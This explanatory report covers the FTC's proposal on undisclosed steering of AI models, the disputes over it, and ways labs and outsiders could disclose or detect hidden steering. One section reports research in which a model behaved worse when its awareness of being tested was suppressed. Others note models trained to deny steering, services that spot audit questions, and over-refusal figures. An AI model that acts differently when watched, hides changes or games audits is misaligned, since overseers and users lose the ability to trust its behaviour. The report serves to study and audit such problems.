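Colorado's original AI Act required AI companies to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, meaning a worse effect on one group than on another, including harm from a customer's own foreseeable use of the output. Colorado repealed those rules before the FTC published its proposal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), but the FTC has similar objections to the replacement.

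The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the three groups, it covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, and excludes AI systems not intended for such uses. Developers must document their tools, and organisations that use them must notify the people affected. When a tool contributes to discrimination that is already illegal, the law divides the blame between the developer and the organisation using it.

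The FTC predicts that a developer worried that Colorado will hold it responsible for a customer's discriminatory decisions will adjust its model's outputs toward equality. This will make the outputs less accurate, and the developer will hide the change from its customers. The FTC concludes that the developer would then have deceived them, that obeying Colorado law would be no excuse, and that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the two conflict.

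Adjusting for equality doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely assuming that it does. The three groups mention an Amazon recruiting tool that turned out to be biased against women. Removing that bias could have made the tool better at finding good candidates. In other cases, adjusting for equality does reduce accuracy. For example, a lender that approves two groups at equal rates, although one repays less often, will make some loans it would have rejected based on its best prediction.

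Sayyed argues that a company could satisfy both governments by following Colorado's law and telling its customers that it does. Arnold & Porter suggests that one could reply that the law still obstructs federal policy by pressing developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully.

Whichever side is right, a policy statement is a poor way to override a state law, so the preemption argument is probably the weakest part of the FTC's proposal. The three groups cite the Federal Communications Commission, which issued a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010 because policy statements don't give an agency power to regulate.

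### No unaltered model to return to

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also dispute the idea that steering takes a model away from a truthful original state. A language model first learns statistical patterns in text, so in the strict technical sense it is accurate when its predictions match that text, even if the text is false. The model is of little practical use at this stage. According to one guide they cite, it may "blabber on forever" because it hasn't learned when to stop.

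Developers then teach the model to answer questions, take turns in a conversation and behave consistently, partly by asking people which of several answers they prefer. Every step involves human judgement. The groups conclude that the FTC can't order a developer to restore an unaltered model, because no useful one ever existed. They compare this to asking whether a search engine's algorithm is "accurate", when a search has no single correct list of results.

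This is a good argument against a general standard of accuracy, but a particular change is still measurable. A developer can run the same model with a steering vector on and off and count the differences. Neither version is neutral, but the comparison would show how the company had changed its customers' answers.

### Viewpoint discrimination

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the US government to favour one side of a debate. The three groups argue that the FTC does this openly, because its examples of distortion are corrections for "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'". They also trace the proposal to Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" and object to extending that order's preferences from the models the government buys to those everyone else uses.

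They ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. The FTC would decide that newspapers had promised to report the truth, then tell any paper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They add that a future commission could use the same power against a model's output on climate change or vaccines. Sayyed, who is much more sympathetic to the FTC's aims, also warns that examples that all lean the same way invite the suspicion that the agency is policing opinions.

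According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, rather than editorial judgement. That reply works better for Fable 5 than for a dispute over historical injustices. The newspaper comparison also doesn't account for an AI company's ability to secretly change one customer's answer, whereas a newspaper's readers all get the same edition and can discuss what it printed.

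### Jawboning

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to restrict or change speech. The three groups fear that the proposal would encourage it even if the FTC never won a case. An investigation is expensive, so a company that can't tell what the rule prohibits may change its model to avoid one. A vague rule would then affect more answers than a precise one, and no court would review it.

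The groups expect the FTC to apply the rule unequally. In July 2025, after an update, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and later that year it praised Elon Musk in absurd terms. The groups say that neither the FTC nor the rest of the administration acted against xAI, which won a $200 million military contract shortly after the "MechaHitler" incident. Trump called Anthropic "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The groups expect Anthropic to be one of the FTC's targets.

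The contrast is good evidence that the administration treats the two companies differently, but weaker evidence that the FTC does, since it hasn't yet enforced the proposal against anyone. The groups also suggest that earlier FTC pressure led Meta to loosen its rules on hateful speech, but Meta announced that change in January 2025, before the FTC had asked for complaints about censorship by technology companies.

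Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, want to restrain officials instead. In June 2026 they introduced the JAWBONE Act. According to the three groups, it would recognise AI providers' right to editorial judgement and allow lawsuits against federal officials who coerce them into adding, altering or removing generated speech. The bill would protect companies from federal pressure to steer their models, but it wouldn't require them to disclose steering they chose themselves.

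### The disclosures that the groups prefer

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF support transparency as long as the disclosures are factual. They discuss three kinds of disclosure that might survive a First Amendment challenge.

| Disclosure | The groups' argument | Would it reveal a steering vector? |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, a short standard summary of technical facts | Works like a nutrition label, and many developers already publish one | Only if the card had to list changes made while the model runs |
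| System prompt | The text already exists, so the company doesn't have to profess any belief | No |
| Benchmark results | Could support claims that a company already makes; not yet reliable enough to require | Only if the tests happened to cover the affected answers |

The groups consider system prompts especially relevant because they set the goals the model prioritises. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of prompts. A disclosure rule would help in cases like Grok's, where xAI blamed an altered prompt, but only if the company published changes as they happened.

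A rule requiring companies to publish their prompts would also be easy to evade. A company could put the same preference into a steering vector or further training, and the published prompt wouldn't show it. The groups' argument about prompts should extend to vectors, since a company could state as a plain fact that it had used one and for which kinds of request. Neither the groups nor the FTC proposes this.

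### Support for the proposal and its status

Outright endorsements of the FTC's proposal are hard to find. Sayyed agrees that undisclosed steering can deceive consumers and that fine print can't fix it, but he recommends eight revisions, including deleting the argument against state laws. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security group, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer-protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), but finds the proposal incomplete. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño of the Cato Institute agree with the FTC in *Public Comment re* (2026) that state AI laws can threaten free speech, but they are more doubtful about letting federal regulators decide what counts as accurate.

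Among organisations with public positions, more oppose the FTC's proposal than support it. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for EFF, urged the agency to focus on its ordinary work of protecting consumers.

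The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version of the proposal by early December 2026. The law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* lists the agency's recent actions against car dealers, a martial arts franchisor and a contact lens retailer, but none over AI steering. In warning letters to health care companies that month, the FTC repeated a principle from the proposal, that obeying another set of rules doesn't excuse deception.

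Separately, the government proposed related contract terms on 17 June 2026 that would require companies selling language models to federal agencies to provide a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC couldn't fairly use a company's agreement to these terms as evidence of what it promises consumers, because the company would have agreed under government pressure.

### Whether public suspicion influenced the FTC

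No documented evidence connects the public anger over Fable 5 with the FTC's proposal. Trump had ordered the statement six months before the model launched on 9 June 2026. The FTC also appears to have been collecting material by 20 May, when the draft's footnotes record a visit to xAI's website, according to Szóka and colleagues.

The draft does include a different suspicion about Anthropic. Sayyed reports that the FTC's main evidence of secret political training is a single April 2026 Fox News story about remarks by an Anthropic employee. According to the story's headline, the employee had suggested that AI "overcorrection" could address historical injustices. Sayyed finds it odd that an agency that demands proof from advertisers would rely on one second-hand account, and suggests that the FTC use its investigative powers to find out whether such steering happens.

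The hidden limits would have been better evidence that a company planned to alter answers without notice. Yet neither Sayyed nor Szóka and colleagues mention them, and the three groups mention Fable 5 only because the government temporarily barred foreigners from using it. No record shows a federal official or a bill citing the hidden limits as a reason for new rules.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came closer to undisclosed steering. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which under federal procurement law means the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, so the label implies some fear of hidden changes. But Trump's complaint, which the three groups quote, was that Anthropic had tried to make the military obey its terms of service. Those terms openly restricted how the military could use Claude, and the groups don't describe any accusation that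 Anthropic had secretly altered the model.

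## How a lab can separate safety steering from content control

No US regulator yet requires AI companies to publish the purpose of their steering vectors, but a company could do so voluntarily. It could also list the interventions in use, test how they affect lawful political answers, tell users when one affects a response, let users report mistakes, and date every change. Companies already do some of this, though mostly for filters and system prompts.

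### A written purpose and scope

A useful statement of purpose covers the harm a company wants to prevent, the requests it means to affect, and the similar requests it means to leave alone. For a hypothetical steering vector, it might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why does the intervention exist? | To prevent help with making nerve agents |
| How does it work? | A classifier flags a request, and the system then adds a steering vector |
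| What should it affect? | Questions about making, buying or spreading the agents |
| What should it leave alone? | The history of chemical warfare, the treatment of poisoning, debates on arms control |
| Does it also serve a business purpose? | No |
| Who approved it, and when will they review it? | The head of safeguards, every six months |

A statement of a steering vector's scope can't prove what the company intended. But if the vector also weakened answers about arms control, it would exceed that scope, whatever the motive. Writing the statement costs little money, but it restricts the company, which couldn't quietly reuse the vector for something else without making the statement false. Regulators could treat a false statement as evidence of deception.

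Anthropic published a purpose and a rough scope for Fable 5's restriction on AI development. The awkward question for the company would have been whether the restriction served business purposes, because its reasons included enforcing its ban on competing models.

### What Anthropic publishes about research steering

Anthropic has described steering in much more detail when using it for research. A model may behave well in a safety test only because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic used steering to weaken this suspicion in Claude Mythos 5 and find out how much it mattered. The researchers computed three vectors, one of them by comparing the model's activations on a sentence about an AI undergoing testing with those on a sentence about an AI having a conversation. They also made five control vectors from sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station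 and one about a train leaving it.

They then steered against each vector in 200 test scenarios, at a strength of 0.01, where 1 equals the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. This barely affected the quality of the model's writing. Steering against one vector, built from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, made the model mention its suspicion less often and misbehave more. For example, it more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Steering against the other two vectors had smaller and less consistent effects.

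Some control vectors changed the misbehaviour score by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may come from the disturbance any steering causes. Without the controls, the researchers could easily have attributed the whole increase to reduced suspicion. They also warn that the vector for testing may make the model friendlier and more conversational.

In another experiment, on a somewhat different version of the model, the researchers steered against its awareness that a grader would score its code. The model then hedged less about minor decisions and less often pointed out its own good conduct or said it had followed instructions. The researchers considered these changes mostly superficial but didn't quantify other effects.

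Both experiments are safety uses, because Anthropic was looking for problems in the model rather than altering customers' answers. They also show that a company can publish the sentences used to build a steering vector, its strength and its known side effects. Anthropic published none of these details for Fable 5's hidden limits.

### A public list

A list of all current interventions would have prevented some of the confusion in June, when customers who read only the launch post didn't learn about the hidden limits. If a company says the list is complete, any omission makes that claim false, and an employee, auditor or court can check it against the company's records, though nobody can verify it from the list alone.

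The list should cover system prompts, classifiers and steering vectors, because a company can move a rule from one to another. Anthropic already publishes the system prompt for Claude.ai, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names the model's biology and cybersecurity safeguards and describes programmes that let organisations apply for a less restricted version.

Social media companies have faced similar demands for years. In 2020 and 2021, EFF, Access Now and twelve other organisations wrote the second version of *The Santa Clara Principles*, recommendations on how platforms should explain decisions to remove or restrict posts. The principles recommend that companies publish where they use automated tools, the main criteria those tools apply, and how accuracy differs between languages. Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, endorsed the first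 version, from 2018. An AI developer could publish the same information about each steering vector.

Keeping the list current takes work, and rivals and attackers can learn from it which subjects the company protects, though they could discover many of these by asking the model. The list also can't cover instructions added by a business that builds a product on Claude, because only that business can disclose them.

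### Testing political answers

A before-and-after test comes closest to separating safety from content control. The developer asks the model the same lawful political questions with an intervention on and off, then compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method that a lab could adapt. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as support for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. Another model, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers on three measures:

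- Even-handedness compares the depth, engagement and evidence in the two answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.
- Opposing perspectives covers whether an answer acknowledges the other side.
- Refusals covers whether the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considered the top four roughly equal. The ranking is uncertain because the researchers gave the Claude models, Grok and Llama their system prompts but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

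Another weakness is that Claude graded Claude's answers. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time, but the two models could share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, shows that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

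### Criticism of the even-handedness test

The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic was aligning Claude with current political demands in the United States. It cites a trait Anthropic used in training, respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The "steering" in the headline refers to training and system prompts, not activation steering. Fortune (2025) also noted that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

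Given the timing, political pressure is a plausible reason for publicising the test, but it can't fully explain the work. Anthropic says it had trained models on such traits since early 2024 and reported on political bias since February 2025, months before Trump's order on political bias in AI. Whatever Anthropic's motive, users who dislike the traits may still object to them, which they can do only because Anthropic published them.

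A more basic problem is that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it, as Anthropic itself says in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one party whenever a user asks it to choose. Anthropic's test also uses single, short requests, mostly about US politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test with more realistic, open-ended conversations, though it leaves out answers that rely on web search. A lab that wants to detect the effects of steering would benefit from using both kinds of test.

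The measures can also conflict. Fable 5 presented opposing views in 70% of its answers and was about as even-handed as Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that it refused more often than other recent models. Most of these refusals were partial. For example, when asked for a persuasive essay for one side, the model might write a short outline and then add counterarguments. Anthropic found the one-sided refusals roughly balanced between political directions, so the results aren't evidence of a partisan slant, but a student preparing for a debate might still not get the essay they needed.

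None of these published scores isolates the effect of a steering vector. Anthropic could have compared Fable 5 with Mythos 5 on political prompts, since the two differ only in their safeguards. It made a similar comparison for requests to help with AI safety research, and Fable refused slightly more often. But it didn't run Fable separately on a test of social bias, because it considered the extra safeguards irrelevant to the questions. A biology filter probably is irrelevant to them, but off-target effects often appear in tests that seem irrelevant.

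### What a one-point change means

Suppose a lab asks 2,000 political questions without steering and 2,000 with it, and refusals rise from 4% to 5%. Two runs of the same model would differ slightly by chance, and the standard error estimates how much. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of prompts in each run:

standard error = √[(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

For 2,000 prompts, the standard error is √[(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 2,000], or about 0.0066, so the rise of 0.01 is about 1.5 standard errors. The table compares this test with one that has five times as many prompts. The plausible range extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed rise.

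| Prompts in each run | Refusals before | Refusals after | Size of the rise | Plausible range of the true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80 | 100 | 1.5 standard errors | A fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 500 | 3.4 standard errors | A rise of 0.4 to 1.6 points |

If steering had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the one in the smaller test about one time in eight. The lab can therefore report that it found no clear evidence of a change, but it can't conclude that steering doesn't affect political answers, because the true refusal rate could have risen from 4% to over 6%.

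In the larger test, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a thousand. If nothing else changed between the runs, the lab should say that steering increased political refusals, probably by 0.4 to 1.6 points. It can still argue that the safety benefit is worth the increase.

A lab that wants to claim "no meaningful effect" should decide in advance how large a change would matter. If it chooses half a percentage point, it needs about 12,000 prompts in each run, even if the refusal rate stays at exactly 4%.

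These calculations treat the two runs as independent. A lab that uses the same 2,000 prompts in both runs can learn more by counting the prompts whose outcome changed. Suppose steering turns 25 answers into refusals and 5 refusals into answers. The net rise in refusals is still 20, but its standard error is now √(25 + 5), or about 5.5. The rise is therefore about 3.7 standard errors, so the smaller test does detect the effect. But a lab learns less from 2,000 questions about a handful of topics than from 2,000 varied ones.

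An overall refusal rate can also hide a political slant. If half of the 10,000 prompts come from the left and half from the right, all 100 extra refusals could fall on one side, raising its refusal rate from 4% to 6% while the other side's rate stayed the same. The lab should therefore publish the results for each side as well as the total.

Generating the answers is cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens, so 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost a customer about $500. Writing good questions, checking the grades and repeating the test in other languages would cost much more.

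In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the political prompts, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. Assuming each figure covers all 2,700 prompts in the 1,350 pairs, the difference is nearly six standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But these are two different models, so the comparison can't show which change in their development reduced the refusals.

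### Notice to the user

A notice on each affected answer lets users see where an intervention occurred, which they can't learn from a general policy. Fable 5 already shows notices for its visible filters, and a steering system could show a similar message, such as "Our chemical-weapons safeguard changed this answer. You can ask for a review."

*The Santa Clara Principles* recommend that a notice identify the affected post, the exact rule, how the company detected the problem, and any government involvement. They apply this to reduced visibility as well as removal, and secretly ranking a post lower is fairly similar to secretly weakening an answer. In one respect chatbot users need notice more than social media users do, because they never see the answer that steering replaced, while people whose post is removed already know what it said.

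If a steering vector is always on, users would soon ignore a notice on every answer, so the public list and a permanent label are better places to disclose it. A vector that acts only on certain requests should trigger a notice each time it acts.

As Anthropic warned in June, notifying users also means using a broader filter, which blocks more harmless requests. The absence of a notice doesn't prove that nothing happened, so users still depend on the company's honesty or on independent checks.

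### Reporting mistakes

Appeals can reveal errors that the company's own tests missed. Anthropic lets users report errors in Fable 5's filters. *The Santa Clara Principles* go further, recommending that companies assign each appeal to a reviewer who wasn't involved in the original decision, consider new information from the user, explain the result and publish how many appeals succeed.

A chatbot company can easily remedy a mistaken intervention by generating the answer again without it. Paying people to review appeals costs more, and some of those appeals will come from attackers pretending to be students or doctors.

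The number of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the total number of mistakes. Suppose an intervention affects 10,000 answers, 200 users appeal and 150 win. The intervention was wrong in at least 1.5% of cases, but the true share could be far higher because most users never appeal. The company should also have people check a random sample of the affected answers, including ones that nobody appealed.

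Companies can correct a filter substantially after launch. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If researchers asked similar questions before and after the change, Anthropic later allowed most of the requests that the original filter had blocked. The company kept its restrictions on areas with both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

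### A dated change log

With a dated log of changes to the system, users can check whether a sudden shift in answers coincided with one of them. A match doesn't prove the cause, but it gives an investigator somewhere to start. Keeping the log takes little work if software records each change automatically. Staff who write entries by hand may forget one, and someone making an unauthorised change, as happened at xAI, would have good reason to leave it out.

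Anthropic logs changes to some of its documents. In the log for Fable 5's system card, it recorded on 11 June that it had replaced the original safeguard for AI development. On 25 June it logged a correction to the summary, which had called the model's alignment risk "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic also logged a correction to its political test eleven days after publication, which raised the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%.

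These entries record changes to documents, so they aren't a full history of what customers received. The 11 June entry also omits the old description of the safeguard, so a reader needs an earlier copy to see what Anthropic removed. A better log would keep the old text and record when each change reached users.

It would also record changes to the tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of longer conversations about self-harm on Claude.ai. In September, it listed 100% for the same model and attributed such differences to routine updates to its evaluations. A new model's September score and Fable 5's June score would therefore come from slightly different tests.

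### Elections

Some subjects, such as elections, remain difficult even if a company takes all these steps, because the rules have to stop deception without restricting ordinary campaigning. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on 300 election requests that broke its rules and 300 harmless ones. Without a system prompt, the model handled all but two of the prohibited requests safely and refused none of the harmless ones. With only 300 harmless prompts, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as about 1%.

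In a separate trial, Mythos 5 wrote voter outreach scripts made to look as if they came from local residents. Campaigns routinely write scripts for volunteers, so a rule against deceptive ones should target the false identity, not the political message. The before-and-after test could include honest versions of the same scripts for several parties.

Mistakes are also harder to repair during an election, because a corrected answer is of little use after the vote. *The Santa Clara Principles* suggest faster appeals for political content during election periods.

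### Self-harm and medical claims

Few people dispute the purpose of intervening in cases of self-harm, but a notice about the safeguard might upset someone in a crisis or distract them from getting help. The company could reasonably publish the rule in advance and omit the individual notice. The Santa Clara Principles allow exceptions to notice if the company states them clearly in its policies.

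Anthropic does much of this steering through its system prompt. In longer conversations about self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time without the prompt and 96% with it. Anthropic also uses the prompt to stop Claude from recommending physical discomfort, such as holding ice cubes, as a substitute for self-harm. It calls these methods clinically contested and says research hasn't shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. The rule has a safety purpose, but Anthropic is also taking a side in a medical disagreement.

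Advice about illegal drugs raises the same problem. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic told the model to decline requests for doses, timing and drug combinations, even if the user wanted to reduce harm. The model could still give information that might save a life in the moment. Anthropic admits that it is hard to separate reducing harm from enabling drug use.

The company should publish the evidence behind such a rule and the date it last reviewed the rule, so that doctors and researchers can challenge it. Calling the rule "safety" or "content control" doesn't settle whether it is a good one. Publishing the evidence matters even more for disputed medical claims. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where experts lack a consensus, so someone at the company has to decide whether a consensus exists.

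### Rules that a government requires

A developer may have to restrict lawful speech in one country because of another country's law or an official's informal request. *The Santa Clara Principles* recommend telling users when a government took part in a decision, naming the agency and any local law involved, and publishing the number of government demands by country. They also cover informal arrangements, which could include informal pressure from officials.

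An AI company could mark these interventions separately in its public list. If a government forbids disclosure, the company may not be able to tell the affected user, but it might still be allowed to say that it can't give a full account for that country. Even that statement could be illegal in some places, and the company would then have to decide whether to keep operating there.

When a country requires a restriction, steering has an advantage over training because the lab can turn on a steering vector only for users in that country. A restriction trained into the weights applies everywhere unless the lab maintains separate models. The lab would still need to test the vector for side effects and make sure that travellers and people using a foreign internet connection don't get the wrong version.

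### What to keep from attackers

A company can publish the purpose, subject and test results of an intervention without publishing everything an attacker would need to evade it.

| Information | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and any government involvement | Everyone | Users need it to judge whether the restriction is legitimate |
| Error rates and effects on political answers | Everyone | Totals reveal little about how to evade the safeguard |
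| The detector's exact threshold and the examples used to train it | Vetted auditors | Attackers could use them to find requests that just avoid detection |
| The vector itself | Vetted auditors, or everyone if the risk is low | Someone with a copy of the weights could subtract it |

Whether outsiders have access to a model's weights affects how much a company can safely publish. Anthropic could reveal the sentences behind its research vectors at little risk because outsiders can't add or subtract vectors in Mythos 5. A developer that releases its weights has less to protect, since people can compute a similar vector themselves.

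Notices are harder to make safe than documents because each one helps an attacker work out what triggers the filter. A lab could give one notice per conversation instead of one per answer, which would tell honest users that an answer had been affected but give attackers less information. Users would have more trouble identifying the affected answer, so this compromise makes sense only for the most dangerous subjects.

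Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions for its political test so that others could repeat it. But a developer could also use them to train a model to do well on those questions without making it fairer in general. Publishing most of the questions and giving the rest only to an outside evaluator would preserve much of the openness and make the results harder to game.

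## How outsiders could detect hidden steering

Customers can't check most of what a lab publishes about its interventions. Someone with only a paid account can send requests and compare the answers with those from another source. This can reveal some undisclosed changes, but probably not a rare, conditional one like Fable 5's hidden limits.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a cheap way to make this comparison. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies sell access to the models. Some save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, and don't always tell their customers.

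Models choose words partly at random, so two identical copies can answer the same prompt differently. A tester therefore needs many answers to each prompt, some from a trusted copy, called the reference, and some from the service. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token:

distance = average matches within the reference + average matches within the service − 2 × average matches between the two

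Suppose the reference answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the service answers "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". Two answers from the same source match in two word positions, and answers from different sources match in 1.5 on average. The distance is 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.5) = 1. If the models were identical, the distance would average zero.

The tester can check whether a distance of 1 is unusually large by pooling the answers, repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups, and recalculating the distance each time. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and two of those give a distance of 1, so four answers are too few to tell. Gao and colleagues used about 250 answers from each source, ten for each of 25 prompts.

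When set so that an honest service would fail 5% of the time, the test caught a typical altered model 77.4% of the time. More than half the time, it also caught a Llama model that had been given a little extra training on code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A steering vector with side effects might similarly be detectable on subjects its developer never meant to affect.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024 with a stricter false alarm rate of 1%. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team says it didn't share the research with any of the companies before publication.

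A failed test doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantization, a software bug, a hidden prompt or a steering vector. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official version. It also warns that passing doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the tester chose.

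### Why a rare intervention escapes

A service that alters only some answers is much harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a quantized copy. When only 20% came from the copy, the detection test did no better than chance. The paper also notes that a service could recognise well-known test questions and use the real model for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that is harder to evade in these ways, but Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5 was 0.03% of traffic, far below the 20% in the Llama experiment.

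If an intervention affects a given share of requests, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share)ⁿ

where n is the number of requests in the sample.

| Share of requests affected | Requests needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.03% | About 10,000 |

An audit with 250 requests would have only a 7% chance of including any affected by Fable's limits. An auditor could send 10,000 requests for about $250, assuming answers of 500 tokens each.

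The tester would still have to recognise the affected answers, which can be difficult. In the first row of the table, a fifth of answers are altered, so fourteen requests are enough to include one, yet the statistical test couldn't detect the mixture. A sample of 10,000 would contain about three answers affected by Fable's limits. If a reviewer mistook just 1% of ordinary answers for weakened ones, there would be about 100 false alarms alongside those three.

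The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the service's real traffic. A tester who sent 10,000 questions about recipes and homework would probably never trigger a filter on questions about AI development.

### Targeted prompts and the missing reference

Testers are more likely to detect an intervention if they guess its purpose and choose prompts to match. If 30% of those prompts trigger it, nine prompts give a 95% chance of getting at least one affected answer. For Fable 5, a tester could have written tasks about training language models and equally difficult tasks on another subject, such as weather simulation. Poor results on only the language-model tasks would have been suspicious.

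Suppose Fable solves 60% of the language-model tasks at full strength and 40% when weakened. If every task triggers the limit, a tester needs about 100 answers from each version for an 80% chance of finding a clear difference. If only 30% of the tasks trigger it, the overall success rate drops six points, to 54%, and the tester needs more than 1,000 answers from each version.

But the tester has no full-strength Fable to compare with. Anyone can download Llama and use it as a reference, but Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. Without a reference, a success rate of 40% could just mean that the tasks are hard. A rival's model is a poor substitute because it has different strengths. A vetted partner with access to Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable, might have had a suitable reference, provided Anthropic had left the limit off that version.

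Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's answers with its own earlier ones. This can reveal a change made after launch, but Fable's hidden limits were in place from the first day.

Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each token, which reveals small changes better than the text does. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that OpenAI provided these probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic provided none. The tester would also need reference probabilities to compare them with.

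### Whether a model can notice steering

A simple way to check for steering is to ask the model. Researchers have tested this by adding a steering vector for a concept, such as London, and asking the model whether it detects anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open models detected steering at moderate rates, with no false positives when nobody was steering them. The ability developed during the later stages of training.

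*Steering Awareness* (2025) describes training seven models to notice steering vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the concept 71.2% of the time, without false alarms. But the skill carried over to vectors built by other methods only if they pointed in directions similar to those of the training vectors. The trained models also became easier to steer, so noticing a vector didn't help them resist it.

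*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes what such results mean. A model might detect an unusual signal but be unable to distinguish a change to its activations from something in the prompt. The paper adds a condition with unaltered activations and finds no evidence that models' reports track the alterations themselves.

Even on the more optimistic reading, customers can't rely on a model to tell them it is being steered. The standard experiment tells the model that someone may be steering it, and a company's vector might be very different from the ones researchers have tried. A company could also train its model to deny being steered. A "no" from Claude would therefore be weak evidence, and so would a "yes", because models often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

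### Proof of what ran

A company could instead provide evidence with each answer. In *DiFR* (2025), the service and an outside checker share the seed that determines the model's random choices. The checker then repeats the calculation and should get nearly the same tokens. This method detected heavy quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. When the service also supplied compressed fingerprints of its activations, the checker needed only two tokens.

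*TOPLOC* (2025) describes another kind of activation fingerprint, which takes up less than a thousandth of the storage of a full record. Steering vectors change the activations directly, so they should disturb the fingerprint. But checking it requires a copy of the weights, so the public could check Llama this way but not Claude.

Secure hardware avoids that problem. Some recent Nvidia chips have a protected zone that can certify which software and weights are running inside it. Cai and colleagues found that using the zone reduced the number of tokens a small Llama model produced per second by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. Customers would have to trust the chip maker, and the AI company would have to adopt the system and publish enough about its software to make the certificate useful.

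On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released a third option, a prototype called FlashProve. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, a company first commits to a particular model, then attaches a cryptographic proof that this model produced the answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports the results for a Llama model with 400 billion parameters:

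- Making a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing time as running the model normally.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes.
- Anyone can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

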